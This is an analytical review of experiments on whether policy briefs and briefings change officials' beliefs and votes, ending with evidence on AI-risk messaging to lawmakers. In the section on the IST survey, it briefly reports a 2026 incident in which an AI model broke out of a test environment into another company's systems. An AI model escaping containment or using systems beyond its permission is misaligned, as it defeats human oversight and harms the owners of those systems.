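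In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (2017), Butler, Volden and colleagues asked US municipal officials whether they wanted to learn more about other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures. Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less willing to learn about it. Telling them that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere reduced this reluctance, and so did emphasizing that it had succeeded. A brief can include either kind of information or both.

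The Spanish estimates suggest that an endorser helps most when it shares the recipient's politics. If half of the recipients are on the left and half on the right, a partisan think tank that writes to all of them would gain about 1.67 points with one half and 0.30 with the other. The average, roughly 1 point, is almost the same as the LSE's 0.94. Finding a credible endorser for each side would gain 1.67 points with both. These figures are uncertain, but they give no reason for a neutral organization to adopt a political identity. It would do better to ask partisan groups to pass its brief on to their own side.

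### Can anyone rank the sender against the content?

This evidence doesn't show that the sender matters more than the content. The Spanish researchers deliberately kept the advice the same within each format, so they could isolate the effect of the sender but couldn't measure what would have happened if the advice had been worse, better supported or harder to follow. Changing the content could have had a smaller or larger effect than the 65% increase from an aligned sender.

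The researchers came closest to varying the content when they compared policy briefs with newspaper articles, which different writers had produced. When the endorser was aligned, adoption was nearly identical for the two formats. But both documents summarized the same study and recommended much the same changes, so the comparison tests format and gives no reason to think that the quality of the evidence is unimportant.

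Researchers who varied the content found that it matters. Bergan and colleagues showed local policymakers either weak or strong evidence on four policies. Conservatives were more likely than others to find weak evidence on rent control convincing, but this difference disappeared when the evidence was strong. On cash transfers, conservatives remained less persuaded even by strong evidence, and on the other two policies ideology made little difference. In Nakajima's experiment, a short explanation of the method nearly tripled the weight officials gave to an estimate six weeks later. But these experiments didn't vary the sender's politics, and their results are on different scales from the Spanish ones, so the sizes of the effects can't be meaningfully compared.

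Settling the question requires a factorial experiment, in which researchers vary the sender and the content independently. The simplest version has four groups, each of which receives either strong or weak evidence from either an ally or an opponent. Suppose, hypothetically, that these shares of officials accept the recommendation:

| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 70% | 60% |
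| Opponent | 55% | 45% |

Switching from an opponent to an ally adds 15 points, and switching from weak to strong evidence adds 10, so in this example the sender matters more. The difference between these two effects always equals the difference between two of the groups, here the 60% who accept weak evidence from an ally and the 55% who accept strong evidence from an opponent. Saying that the sender matters more than the content therefore means that officials are more likely to accept a weak brief from an ally than a strong one from an opponent. Neither study tested this, because the Spanish trial had no weak brief and Bergan and colleagues did not use allies or opponents as senders.

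An experiment on beliefs could be quite small. To detect a 10-point difference between those two groups, researchers would need about 390 officials in each of the four groups, or nearly 1,600 in total, which is how many completed the Spanish survey. An experiment on adoption would be much harder. If about 3% of towns adopt the advice and the difference is one point, each group needs roughly 4,600 towns. The total would be more than 18,000, over twice the number of municipalities in Spain (8,131).

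Even a large experiment that varied both sender and content could compare their effects only for the senders and documents the researchers chose. If they compared a party's own think tank with its bitterest rival, using two good briefs that differed slightly in clarity, the sender would probably matter more. The content would probably matter more if the senders were two moderately trusted universities and the researchers compared a sound study with an obviously flawed one. A useful test would be based on choices that organizations face in practice, such as whether to spend a month improving a brief's evidence or finding a sender the official trusts.

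## From changed beliefs to votes and policies

The clearest case of research changing what governments do comes from Brazil, where Hjort and colleagues told mayors about a cheap way to collect more tax and later checked which towns were using it. They worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan association, at its 2016 convention for mayors about to begin a term. The sample was 1,818 mayors of municipalities with 5,000 to 100,000 inhabitants. The researchers randomly chose 881 to invite, by email and text message, to a 45-minute session on raising local revenue, and did not invite the other 937.

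### Teaching mayors about taxpayer letters

At the session, a Brazilian instructor explained what an impact evaluation is, showed the mayors a sample letter reminding people to pay their taxes, and presented the results of several trials. In one trial in Peru, simple reminders had raised compliance by 10%, and letters that also included the fact that most people pay on time had raised it by 20%. The mayors then had 15 minutes for questions and left with a printed policy brief covering the same material.

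Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities' tax officials and mayors. In the control group, 31.7% of respondents said their municipality sent reminders. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points.

The researchers got that figure by comparing everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't, then scaling up the difference on the assumption that the invitation affected only those who attended. Comparing mayors who attended with mayors who didn't would have been misleading, because younger and university-educated mayors were more likely to attend. Undoing the scaling gives the effect of the invitation alone, called the intention-to-treat effect, which is 0.379 × 10.3, or about 3.9 points. The direct estimate is 4.0 points,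 probably because attendance was slightly higher among municipalities that answered the survey. An organization planning a similar session should expect the intention-to-treat effect.

The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of attending runs from about zero to 21 points, and the result is just short of significance at the 5% level (*p* = 0.052). The evidence on the wording of the letters is firmer. Only 11% of the control group used reminders saying that most people pay on time, and attending raised this share by 10.5 points (standard error 3.7). The instructor had recommended this wording, so the increase is good evidence that some mayors followed the advice. Attending had no detectable effect on online procurement, which the session didn't cover, or on financial incentives for taxpayers.

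These results come from what officials said over the phone, which is weaker evidence than a public record. Mayors in the control group were more likely than tax officials to say that their municipality sent reminder letters (37% against 28%), so some respondents were probably mistaken or exaggerating. But the estimated effect was about 10 percentage points among tax officials too, and they had less reason to please the researchers. Hjort and colleagues couldn't observe whether the letters brought in more tax.

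### How much the printed brief contributed

The trial can't show how much of the effect came from the brief. Mayors who attended also heard a presentation, saw a letter they could copy and had their questions answered. The invitation mentioned Columbia and Harvard, and the host was an association that mayors trusted. Any of these could have mattered more than the brief.

Invited mayors who didn't attend later received an email with a link to the brief. Few clicked on it, but if the emailed brief raised adoption by, say, one point among absent mayors, the estimated effect of attending would fall from 10.3 points to about 8.7. To isolate the brief's effect, researchers would need one group that attended a session without the brief and another that received the brief without a session.

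Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a plain recommendation might have worked as well as the evidence in the session. They doubt that mayors were simply learning that reminder letters exist, since almost a third of the control group already used them. Attending the session did change beliefs. Measured against the session's figure of 12%, people in the control group misjudged the letters' effect by about 7 points, and attending reduced this error by 1.4 points. Tax officials who hadn't been at the convention also became more accurate, perhaps because their mayor passed on the brief.

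From these results, the researchers calculate that each one-point improvement in accuracy raised adoption by about 8 points. They divide the session's effect on adoption by its effect on beliefs, which is valid only if the session affected adoption entirely through beliefs. That assumption would fail if, for example, a mayor copied the sample letter because it was convenient. The calculation therefore doesn't prove that changed beliefs caused the changes in policy.

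Other conditions also favoured adoption in Brazil. Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and offend few voters, and a mayor can introduce them without a vote. Spanish towns had even less to lose by improving their Wikipedia pages, yet months of emails from a politically aligned think tank raised adoption by only 1.68 percentage points. The Brazilian invitation raised adoption by more percentage points, but the relative increase was smaller (13%, against about 65% in Spain) because reminder letters were already much more common than Wikipedia improvements.

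### Briefing state legislators

Legislators rarely have a mayor's power to adopt a policy alone, but they can cosponsor a bill, which means publicly adding their name to it. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) used cosponsorship to test whether briefings change legislators' positions. In 2015, Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group in a southern US state legislature, and briefed 76 legislators on bills to help former soldiers.

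For each legislator, Zelizer randomly chose four of 16 bills to discuss. He handed over a one-page report on each bill, covering the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost. One bill concerned a state scholarship that stopped after a fixed number of course credits. Students training as military officers took extra courses and so could lose a year of funding. The bill exempted those courses, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year.

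Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had discussed with Zelizer, compared with 8.1% of those they had not. After adjusting for differences between bills and legislators, the increase is about five percentage points (standard error 1.7), or more than 60% of the baseline. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), a podcast interview, Zelizer says that talking to 20 legislators persuaded one to cosponsor a bill. That is the rate for a single bill, and each meeting covered four, so five meetings produced about one extra cosponsorship.

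One of the bills had a serious drafting error, which Zelizer pointed out in his briefing. Among legislators he had not briefed on it, 78% cosponsored the bill and 93% voted for it. Among those he had briefed, both figures were about 16 percentage points lower, even though the sponsor had corrected the error by the time of the vote. This is the best sign that legislators responded to the content, because a briefing that merely drew attention to a bill should not have reduced support. But this is only one bill, which Zelizer picked out afterwards, and only 21 legislators had heard his criticism.

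That bill also accounted for nearly half of all cosponsorships in the trial. When it is excluded, the reported figures imply that briefings raised cosponsorship from 3.6% to 9.9%. Favourable briefings on ordinary bills were therefore more effective than the headline figure suggests.

Briefings mostly affected legislators who were already inclined to agree with the bill's sponsor. Zelizer measured that inclination by how often a legislator had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. Briefings made little difference among legislators who had rarely done so. At the average level of agreement, cosponsorship was 10.7% with a briefing and 5.1% without. So the briefings seem to have worked more by getting likely supporters to cosponsor than by winning over opponents.

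Cosponsoring a bill does not make it policy. Legislators may sign a bill because they lose little by signing, and the scholarship bill failed despite its broad appeal, probably because of its cost. Only six of the 16 bills reached a vote in the House, and only the one with the drafting error drew any opposition. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence on whether briefings can change the outcome of a close vote.

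### When lobbyists provide the information

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four similar experiments with lobbyists, and none increased support for the lobbyists' bills. One took place in the same southern legislature in 2016. A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed some legislators in person, and a caucus staff member gave others the same information.

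The other three experiments took place in a northern state between 2016 and 2018. In two, a college's lobbyist asked all legislators to tweet their support for two education programmes. The lobbyist also sent each legislator a one-page report on one of the programmes, chosen at random, so the other programme served as the control. In the third, the president of an association of colleges emailed some legislators about student aid and asked them to tweet, while the control group heard nothing from the president.

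The table shows these results next to those of Zelizer's 2015 trial. The differences are in percentage points, adjusted for each bill's popularity.

| Year | Who provided the information | Action | Control group | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Caucus intern, in person | Cosponsoring | 8.1% | +5.0 (1.7) |
| 2016 | Caucus staff member, in person | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | +4.0 (3.1) |
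| 2016 | Veterans' advocate, in person | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| 2016 | College lobbyist, by email | Tweeting | 2.9% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| 2017 | College lobbyist, by email and post | Tweeting | 3.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| 2018 | Head of college association, by email | Tweeting | 0% | 0 |

Camp and colleagues conclude that policy information can influence legislators, but that legislators are wary of it when it comes from a lobbyist. The evidence for this wariness is weak. Before adjustment, cosponsorship was 10 points higher with the staff member's briefings than in the control group, but those briefings happened to cover two popular bills unusually often. After adjustment, the difference is 4 points, and the true effect could easily be zero. The gap between the staff member and the advocate is about 5 points, with a standard error of nearly 4, so it could also be due to chance.

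The staff member was Zelizer himself, who had also given the briefings the year before. He may have been unusually well prepared, and as the researcher, he had a stake in the briefings' success. The 2016 experiment is the second of his two briefing trials, so it is not an independent replication.

Some legislators may have missed the lobbyists' emails, though a few offices replied. Missed emails also can't explain the advocate's results, since he met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. Timing may have mattered more. The lobbyists contacted legislators when the bills were largely final, and many legislators may have already decided by then. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists could have more influence earlier, when legislators are still drafting a bill.

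In the 2016 and 2017 email experiments, the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet about both programmes, so the comparison measures only what a one-page report adds to a request. The report had no detectable additional effect. The results make an increase of five percentage points, like that in Zelizer's 2015 trial, very unlikely. They don't rule out the same proportional increase, because 60% of a 3% baseline is only about two points. Despite the zeros from 2018, the true rate among legislators who received the email could have been as high as 3%.

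Camp and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Grose and colleagues (2022), in which lobbying legislators' staff raised the legislators' public support for an education budget item by 12 points. The lobbying worked when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner, but not when they met in the capitol building. Dinner gives a lobbyist more time and a more attentive listener, but the guest may also feel obliged to return the favour, so the result doesn't show that the information itself was persuasive.

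The trials with positive results all involved personal contact, but the advocate's meetings show that contact isn't always enough. Legislators may respond to someone they see as working for them, which would fit the results for both the caucus intern and the matched researchers in the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, but these trials are too small to establish this. The results so far for one-pagers emailed by an interest group are discouraging.

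### Spread between colleagues

A briefing may also influence people who never received it. In the southern legislature, most members shared an office suite with one or two others, usually friends from the same party. Zelizer, who had a desk in one of these suites, noticed that the assistants in the common room talked all day. In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, Zelizer combined the 2015 and 2016 trials to test whether briefing one legislator changed what an officemate did.

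The table shows how often legislators cosponsored a bill depending on who had heard the staff briefing on it. The last column gives the estimated effect after adjusting for differences between bills and legislators.

| Who received the briefing | Cosponsored | Adjusted effect, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.4% | |
| Officemate only | 19.1% | +3.5 (1.6) |
| Legislator only | 20.8% | +4.5 (1.9) |
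| Both | 19.7% | +11.8 (2.9) |

Zelizer estimates that officemates were about 80% as affected as the legislators he briefed, based on an indirect effect of 3.5 points and a direct effect of 4.5. In a summary for the London School of Economics, he wrote that for every ten legislators convinced by a report, eight of their officemates followed. But the standard errors are large enough that the true ratio could be close to zero or well above 100%. Zelizer put it at about 60% in the 2022 interview. In the *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018), which analyse the 2016 trial separately, the effect on officemates is larger than the effect on the briefed legislators (6.4 points against 4.4).

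Zelizer also concludes that hearing about a bill from both sources had more effect than the two separate effects combined. This conclusion depends heavily on the adjustment, because the unadjusted rate was no higher when both officemates had received a briefing than when only one had. There were only 88 such cases, so the finding needs replication.

There is stronger evidence that some influence spread. Briefings affected officemates' positions on bills that reached the House floor (an indirect effect of 8.6 points) but not on bills that died in committee (0.3 points). This makes sense if legislators ask a colleague about a bill only when they have to vote on it. The timing is also consistent with influence spreading, since briefings began to affect the legislators who received them around the eighth or ninth week of the session and their officemates one to four weeks later. Zelizer thinks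 officemates were probably copying positions they had seen their colleagues take, which they could do without learning anything about the evidence.

Earlier experiments found that legislators had little influence on each other. One used the random allocation of offices in the US Congress and detected no consequential influence between neighbours. But unlike those neighbours, the officemates in Zelizer's study had chosen each other, and people are more likely to take advice from friends.

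Christian Fong, a political scientist interviewed in the same Niskanen Center podcast, found signs of something similar in Congress. He studied members who joined a committee mid-term and so became better informed about its subject. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new member's bills then voted with that member about four more times per session on the committee's issues. These pairs already agreed on 73% of votes, so there was limited room for change. The study wasn't randomized, but because the members switched mid-term, an election or a new agenda is less likely to explain the result.

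A useful briefing can also look ineffective in a trial if its effects spread between colleagues. Suppose a briefing raises one legislator's support by five points and, indirectly, an officemate's by four. A trial that briefed one person in each two-person office and used the other as the control would find an effect of one point, even though the briefing raised support by a combined nine points per office. Researchers can avoid this by randomizing whole offices, but that leaves them with fewer units to compare.

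Zelizer also tested group discussion with a bipartisan caucus of first-term legislators, which randomly selected bills to discuss at its meetings. Members became more likely to cosponsor and vote for those bills. *Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change*, a summary of the published version, reports that support doubled, with few changes to the bills themselves.

Support increased most among legislators who were not in the sponsor's party. Without a discussion, these legislators were less likely to support a bill than their general ideology would predict, and discussion nearly eliminated this gap. Zelizer suggests that legislators hear little about the other party's bills and so have more to learn about them. This result is more hopeful than that of the individual briefings, which mainly moved people already inclined to agree. However, veterans' affairs and the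 topics of a bipartisan caucus may be unusually easy to discuss across party lines. Because the caucus randomized bills, the precision of the results also depends on the number of bills, which was much smaller than the number of individual decisions.

### Information about voters

Legislators have to win elections, so they may respond more to what their voters think than to what a study found. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed people across New Mexico about proposals their legislators would soon vote on. They then sent half of the state's 70 House members, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Members who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion.

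In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Cole randomly chose Michigan state legislators to receive phone calls from constituents in favour of a bill against bullying in schools. The calls raised the probability that a legislator supported the bill by about 12 percentage points. In another experiment, by Yan (2020), calls to state legislators from an interest group's staff about its bill had no effect, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents had one, according to Camp and colleagues.

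These effects are larger than most effects of policy information, and two of the studies measured votes. But New Mexico's House has only 70 members and Michigan's whole legislature has 148, so the estimates are probably too high. A legislator who gets a call from a constituent also learns that somebody is watching how they vote, as well as what the constituent thinks.

The New Mexico letters worked even though they contained no argument about whether the proposals were good policy. Legislators presumably wanted to know their voters' views and had no easy way to find out. A brief on a policy's effects rarely meets such a pressing need, unless the official already has to decide on that policy. Adding local polling to a brief might therefore do more to change votes than adding another study, although none of these trials compared the two directly. If an organization's position is unpopular,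 however, accurate polling would give legislators a reason to vote against it.

### When a government doesn't use its own results

Officials sometimes fail to adopt a policy they have tested themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 US cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists. Most tested changes to letters, emails or other messages to residents, such as a clearer request to pay a bill. The cities later adopted a version from the trial in only 27% of the 73 trials.

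Adoption depended most on whether the city had been sending the message before the trial. Stronger results did not make adoption much more likely. Cities kept the new version about two-thirds of the time when the trial had improved an existing letter, but only about one time in eight when it had introduced a new message. The researchers attribute this to organizational inertia. An existing letter already has a budget, a schedule and someone responsible for sending it, so the city only has to leave the improved wording in place. A new one needs all three, and the staff who ran the trial may have moved on.

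The researchers didn't randomize which trials used existing messages, so the two kinds of trial may have differed in other ways. Still, this study is a good test of whether officials act when they have the evidence. These cities had evidence from their own residents that their own staff had helped collect, and most of the changes it covered were cheap. Disbelief and ignorance are therefore unlikely to explain why so many didn't act. Participants in the nutrition trial who wanted to change their organizations' policies described similar obstacles.

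Inertia also helps explain why a brief can persuade many more officials than it moves to act. A brief that asks for a change to an existing form, contract or budget line probably has a better chance than one that asks for a new programme. Naming the office that can make the change would also help. None of these trials tested that advice, but it follows from where adoption failed in the cities.

### How many officials a trial needs

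Action is rarer than belief, and trials of rare outcomes need many participants. Suppose researchers want to detect the increase that aligned think tanks produced in Spain, where 2.55% of control towns and 4.23% of treated towns made a recommended change. The number of participants needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

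where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two adoption rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% statistical power. With these rates, the top of the fraction is 7.84 × 0.0654, or 0.512, and the bottom is 0.0168 squared, or 0.000282. The answer is about 1,800 officials in each group, or 3,600 altogether.

No national legislature has that many members; the largest, China's National People's Congress, has just under 3,000. If all 535 members of the US Congress took part, the trial could reliably detect an effect only if the brief tripled the adoption rate, from 2.55% to about 8%. If the true effect is half the Spanish estimate, the required sample rises to about 6,400 in each group.

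Even the Brazilian trial was small by this standard. To detect a rise of four points from 31.7%, researchers would need about 2,200 municipalities in each group, but the phone survey reached roughly 700 to 750. The trial's result may well be real, but a repeat could easily find no significant effect.

Zelizer found an effect with 76 legislators because each made 16 decisions. He could compare each legislator's decisions on the four bills they had discussed with their decisions on the other 12, so differences between legislators didn't affect the comparison. If researchers briefed every member of Congress on four of 16 bills, they would have 8,560 decisions to analyse, enough to detect an increase as small as the Spanish one. They would have to assume that briefing someone on one bill doesn't affect their view of the others. They would also need enough minor, similar bills, so the method can't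 test a brief about one major decision that each legislator makes only once.

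## What has been measured about AI risk messages and officials

No published randomized trial appears to have measured officials' beliefs about catastrophic AI risk before and after they read a brief, though one may be under way or registered. Schiff and Schiff came closest by emailing state legislators, but they measured clicks and webinar attendance rather than beliefs. The rest of the evidence comes from surveys of officials, a campaign group's record of its own briefings in the UK Parliament, and tests on the public.

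Some advocates assume that officials are unworried because nobody has talked to them. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. This is one advocate's guess, and it does not match what American security officials say when asked.

### What officials already believe

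*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent evidence, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 national security practitioners answered more than 70 questions. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council, and few studies of beliefs about AI reach people this senior.

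Their median forecast for AI that matches humans in every domain was 2032, and 80% of them expected it by 2035. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

The practitioners were much less worried about mass death. Only 26% saw a 10% or higher chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050. Most put it lower, typically between 1% and 5%, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many of them must therefore think that AI could escape human control without killing millions. The phrase "outside human control" is vague enough to cover anything from a runaway program that engineers shut down in a day to a permanent loss of power over the world. When asked to pick the three biggest AI threats to US security, 72%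 included deliberate misuse by adversaries, and 39% included people gradually ceding decisions to AI.

These figures suggest that a brief would tell most of this audience nothing new by saying that human-level AI may arrive in the early 2030s. An argument that loss of control could kill millions could be more useful, because it would challenge what they believe.

The finding that IST publicized most is weaker than it sounds. The report's summary says that 61% of those who answered both questions rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both. About 25 of them chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit. Another nine chose the same range for both, so they could have thought the risk was above or below their limit. The 61% is therefore about 34 people, or 31% of the full sample, but the foreword calls them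 "a majority of respondents". In Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a write-up of the launch event, Tkeshelashvili says respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but their median estimate was 33%, so at least half of them thought it more likely not to happen.

The sample probably leans towards people who take AI seriously. IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and their suggestions, and offered them $150 each. More than half named technology or technology policy as a field of expertise, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in every domain), supported the project. The foreword says IST chose the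 sample size to avoid bias in either direction, but a larger sample does not correct bias in who takes part. The methods chapter, however, warns that the results may not represent any wider group.

The answers may also be out of date. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) closed the survey on 15 July. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reports of other incidents followed. In IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Tkeshelashvili says she is sure the incidents would have influenced the results. That seems likely, but nobody has published a repeat of the survey to show by how much.

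Two older surveys give some idea of how fast officials' views can change. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, put the same questions to 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and to 504 a year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's overall effect to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
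| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Support government regulation of AI | 56% | 74% |
| Support among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Support among Republicans | 43% | 68% |

These changes are far too large to be sampling error. The results are now dated, and the officials worried mainly about surveillance (83% expected more of it) and misinformation (69%), with little about catastrophe. But their views shifted by about 20 points in one year with no organized briefing to explain it, so every before-and-after comparison in this area risks mistaking a wider shift in opinion for the effect of a briefing. If a campaign had briefed all 504 officials in early 2023, it could easily have claimed credit for the change.

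Local officials were also much less confident in their understanding of AI than the IST sample. In the two surveys combined, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. A brief would more often help them form a first opinion than revise an existing one, and in the nutrition trial a brief was most effective at helping people form first opinions.

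### ControlAI's briefings in the UK Parliament

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has made the largest documented attempt to persuade lawmakers about AI risk. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, the group's lead on the UK Parliament, describes the 140 introductory briefings she gave between September 2024 and February 2026, usually with a colleague. Of these, 126 were to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff alone. About 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords, and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

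After each briefing, ControlAI asked the lawmaker to back a public statement, and by February 2026 more than 100 had done so. The group started with no contacts in Parliament, wrote to lawmakers cold and followed up persistently. In an earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025), García Martínez says a typical briefing lasted 45 minutes and that 80% to 85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI.

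Staff and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but lawmakers did. The signatures are public, so this evidence doesn't depend on what lawmakers said in meetings. García Martínez was herself wary of relying on their comments, because parliamentarians are polite and won't tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time. She also noticed little difference between the parties and found that a lawmaker's background mattered more. This is one person's impression, but it comes from well over a hundred meetings.

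The record can't show how many lawmakers signed because of a briefing. Everyone García Martínez briefed had agreed to meet a group that campaigns on AI risk, and people who accept that invitation are probably more open to the message than those who ignore it. There was also no control group. Suppose that ControlAI wrote to 1,000 lawmakers, 126 met its staff and 60 of those signed. That would be nearly half of the lawmakers it met, but only 6% of those it contacted. If 40 of the 60 would have signed without a meeting, after reading the statement in an email, the meetings would have produced 20 signatures.

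The hypothetical is plausible, because many lawmakers did sign without a briefing. There were 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 and more than 160 meetings, according to an assessment co-written by lgonza of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI. About 48.5% of lawmakers who had not yet backed the campaign signed after a meeting. If each of 160 meetings had been with a different lawmaker who hadn't signed, that rate would give about 78 signatures, leaving about 47 that came by another route. The assessment attributes five to ten of these to emails from constituents.

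The signing rate after a meeting had risen from about one in three in May 2025. ControlAI may have become better at briefing. Another explanation, from García Martínez, is that once 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues, and lawmakers found it easier to join people they trusted. Cosponsorship seemed to spread in a similar way between officemates in Zelizer's experiments. Lawmakers who signed because people they trusted had signed may have learned little about AI.

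A signature also doesn't measure belief. The first sentence of the statement reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, which is true whatever the reader thinks of the risk. The statement then says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. An MP who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million could honestly sign it. García Martínez reasonably treats signing as an acknowledgement of concern about extinction, but a signature doesn't show how likely the signatories think extinction is or whether they thought differently before the meeting. Other lawmakers may share the concern but refuse to sign because they don't want to go against their party.

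Signing is better understood as an action, like cosponsoring a bill. On that measure ControlAI has done well. The Torchbearer assessment compares it with eight other British campaigns and finds that ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, against 87 for the campaign for a referendum on EU membership and 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign. The assessment discloses its authors' conflict of interest and says that ControlAI could comment on a draft. Such comparisons can show that a campaign grew unusually fast, but they are a poor substitute for a control group because the campaigns differed in what they asked for, when they ran and what was in the news.

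ControlAI could get much better evidence without briefing any extra people. Its few staff can't meet every lawmaker at once, so they could choose at random which ones to approach first, then compare signatures between that group and the rest before contacting the rest. A short survey of both groups would also show whether beliefs had changed. Support spreading between colleagues would make the comparison less clear, and the comparison would have been cleaner in 2024, when hardly anyone had signed.

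### Why changes in UK policy are not evidence that the briefings worked

ControlAI's work has led to some parliamentary activity. In March 2026, Alex Sobel, an MP who supports the campaign, worked with the group to draft an amendment that would let the government order data centres or AI models to be shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it. Two House of Lords debates in January had also dealt with superintelligence.

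The government was harder to persuade. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's proposed ban, and that the government replied that this was not the right approach. A written answer of 28 September, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), repeated the policy that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. These responses don't prove that the briefings failed, because most of the briefings were with backbenchers, who don't set government policy.

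By the same reasoning, nobody can credit the briefings with any government action since, because too much else was happening. The incidents of July and August 2026 gave ministers a reason to worry whether or not anyone had briefed them, and the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on one. More than 1,000 people working at leading AI companies signed a letter warning that AI could outrun their ability to control it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the US and the UK amid growing fears that powerful systems could escape human control. García Martínez herself names the spread of sexualized deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress as outside causes of Parliament's growing interest.

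The Torchbearer assessment counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry or its supporters between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI. It nonetheless concludes that ControlAI was clearly the main reason parliamentarians began to speak out about extinction, because this has happened only in the UK. That may be right, but the UK also held the first international AI safety summit and set up a government institute to study the most advanced models, so its lawmakers may already have been unusually receptive.

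### What arguments do to the public's estimates

Researchers have tested arguments about AI risk on the public, but they did not recruit any participants as officials. These studies are therefore better evidence of how an argument works than of how an official would respond.

In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, members of the American public estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Each then read one of eleven short arguments and gave a new estimate. In the main round, with about 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose about 1.3 percentage points from 24%.

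The effect is small, and there may be none at all. If 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. One of the eleven arguments was a control, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to producing music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the three worst at raising estimates. Participants changed their estimates more often in both directions when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to land on the same number twice. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and its results are best read with that in mind.

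AI Impacts got its most striking result in an earlier round of its study, when counterarguments appeared under each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. A split that uneven is unlikely to be due to chance. But AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in a later round rather than randomly assigning who saw them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the result holds up, a brief that honestly lists objections but doesn't answer them could leave readers less worried than they were before.

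The argument from expert opinion did worst. A commenter on the post suggested that this was because it cited experts who put the chance of human extinction at perhaps 5%, when many readers had started with a much higher number. By the weighted-average formula for updating beliefs, a reader who starts at 24% and trusts the experts should lower their estimate. The same statistic might raise the estimates of the practitioners in the IST survey, most of whom put the chance of extinction below 1%. Whether a statistic alarms or reassures readers depends on what they already believed, which the writer of a brief usually doesn't know.

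### An evening at Harvard

A longer and more personal presentation changed people's views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions.

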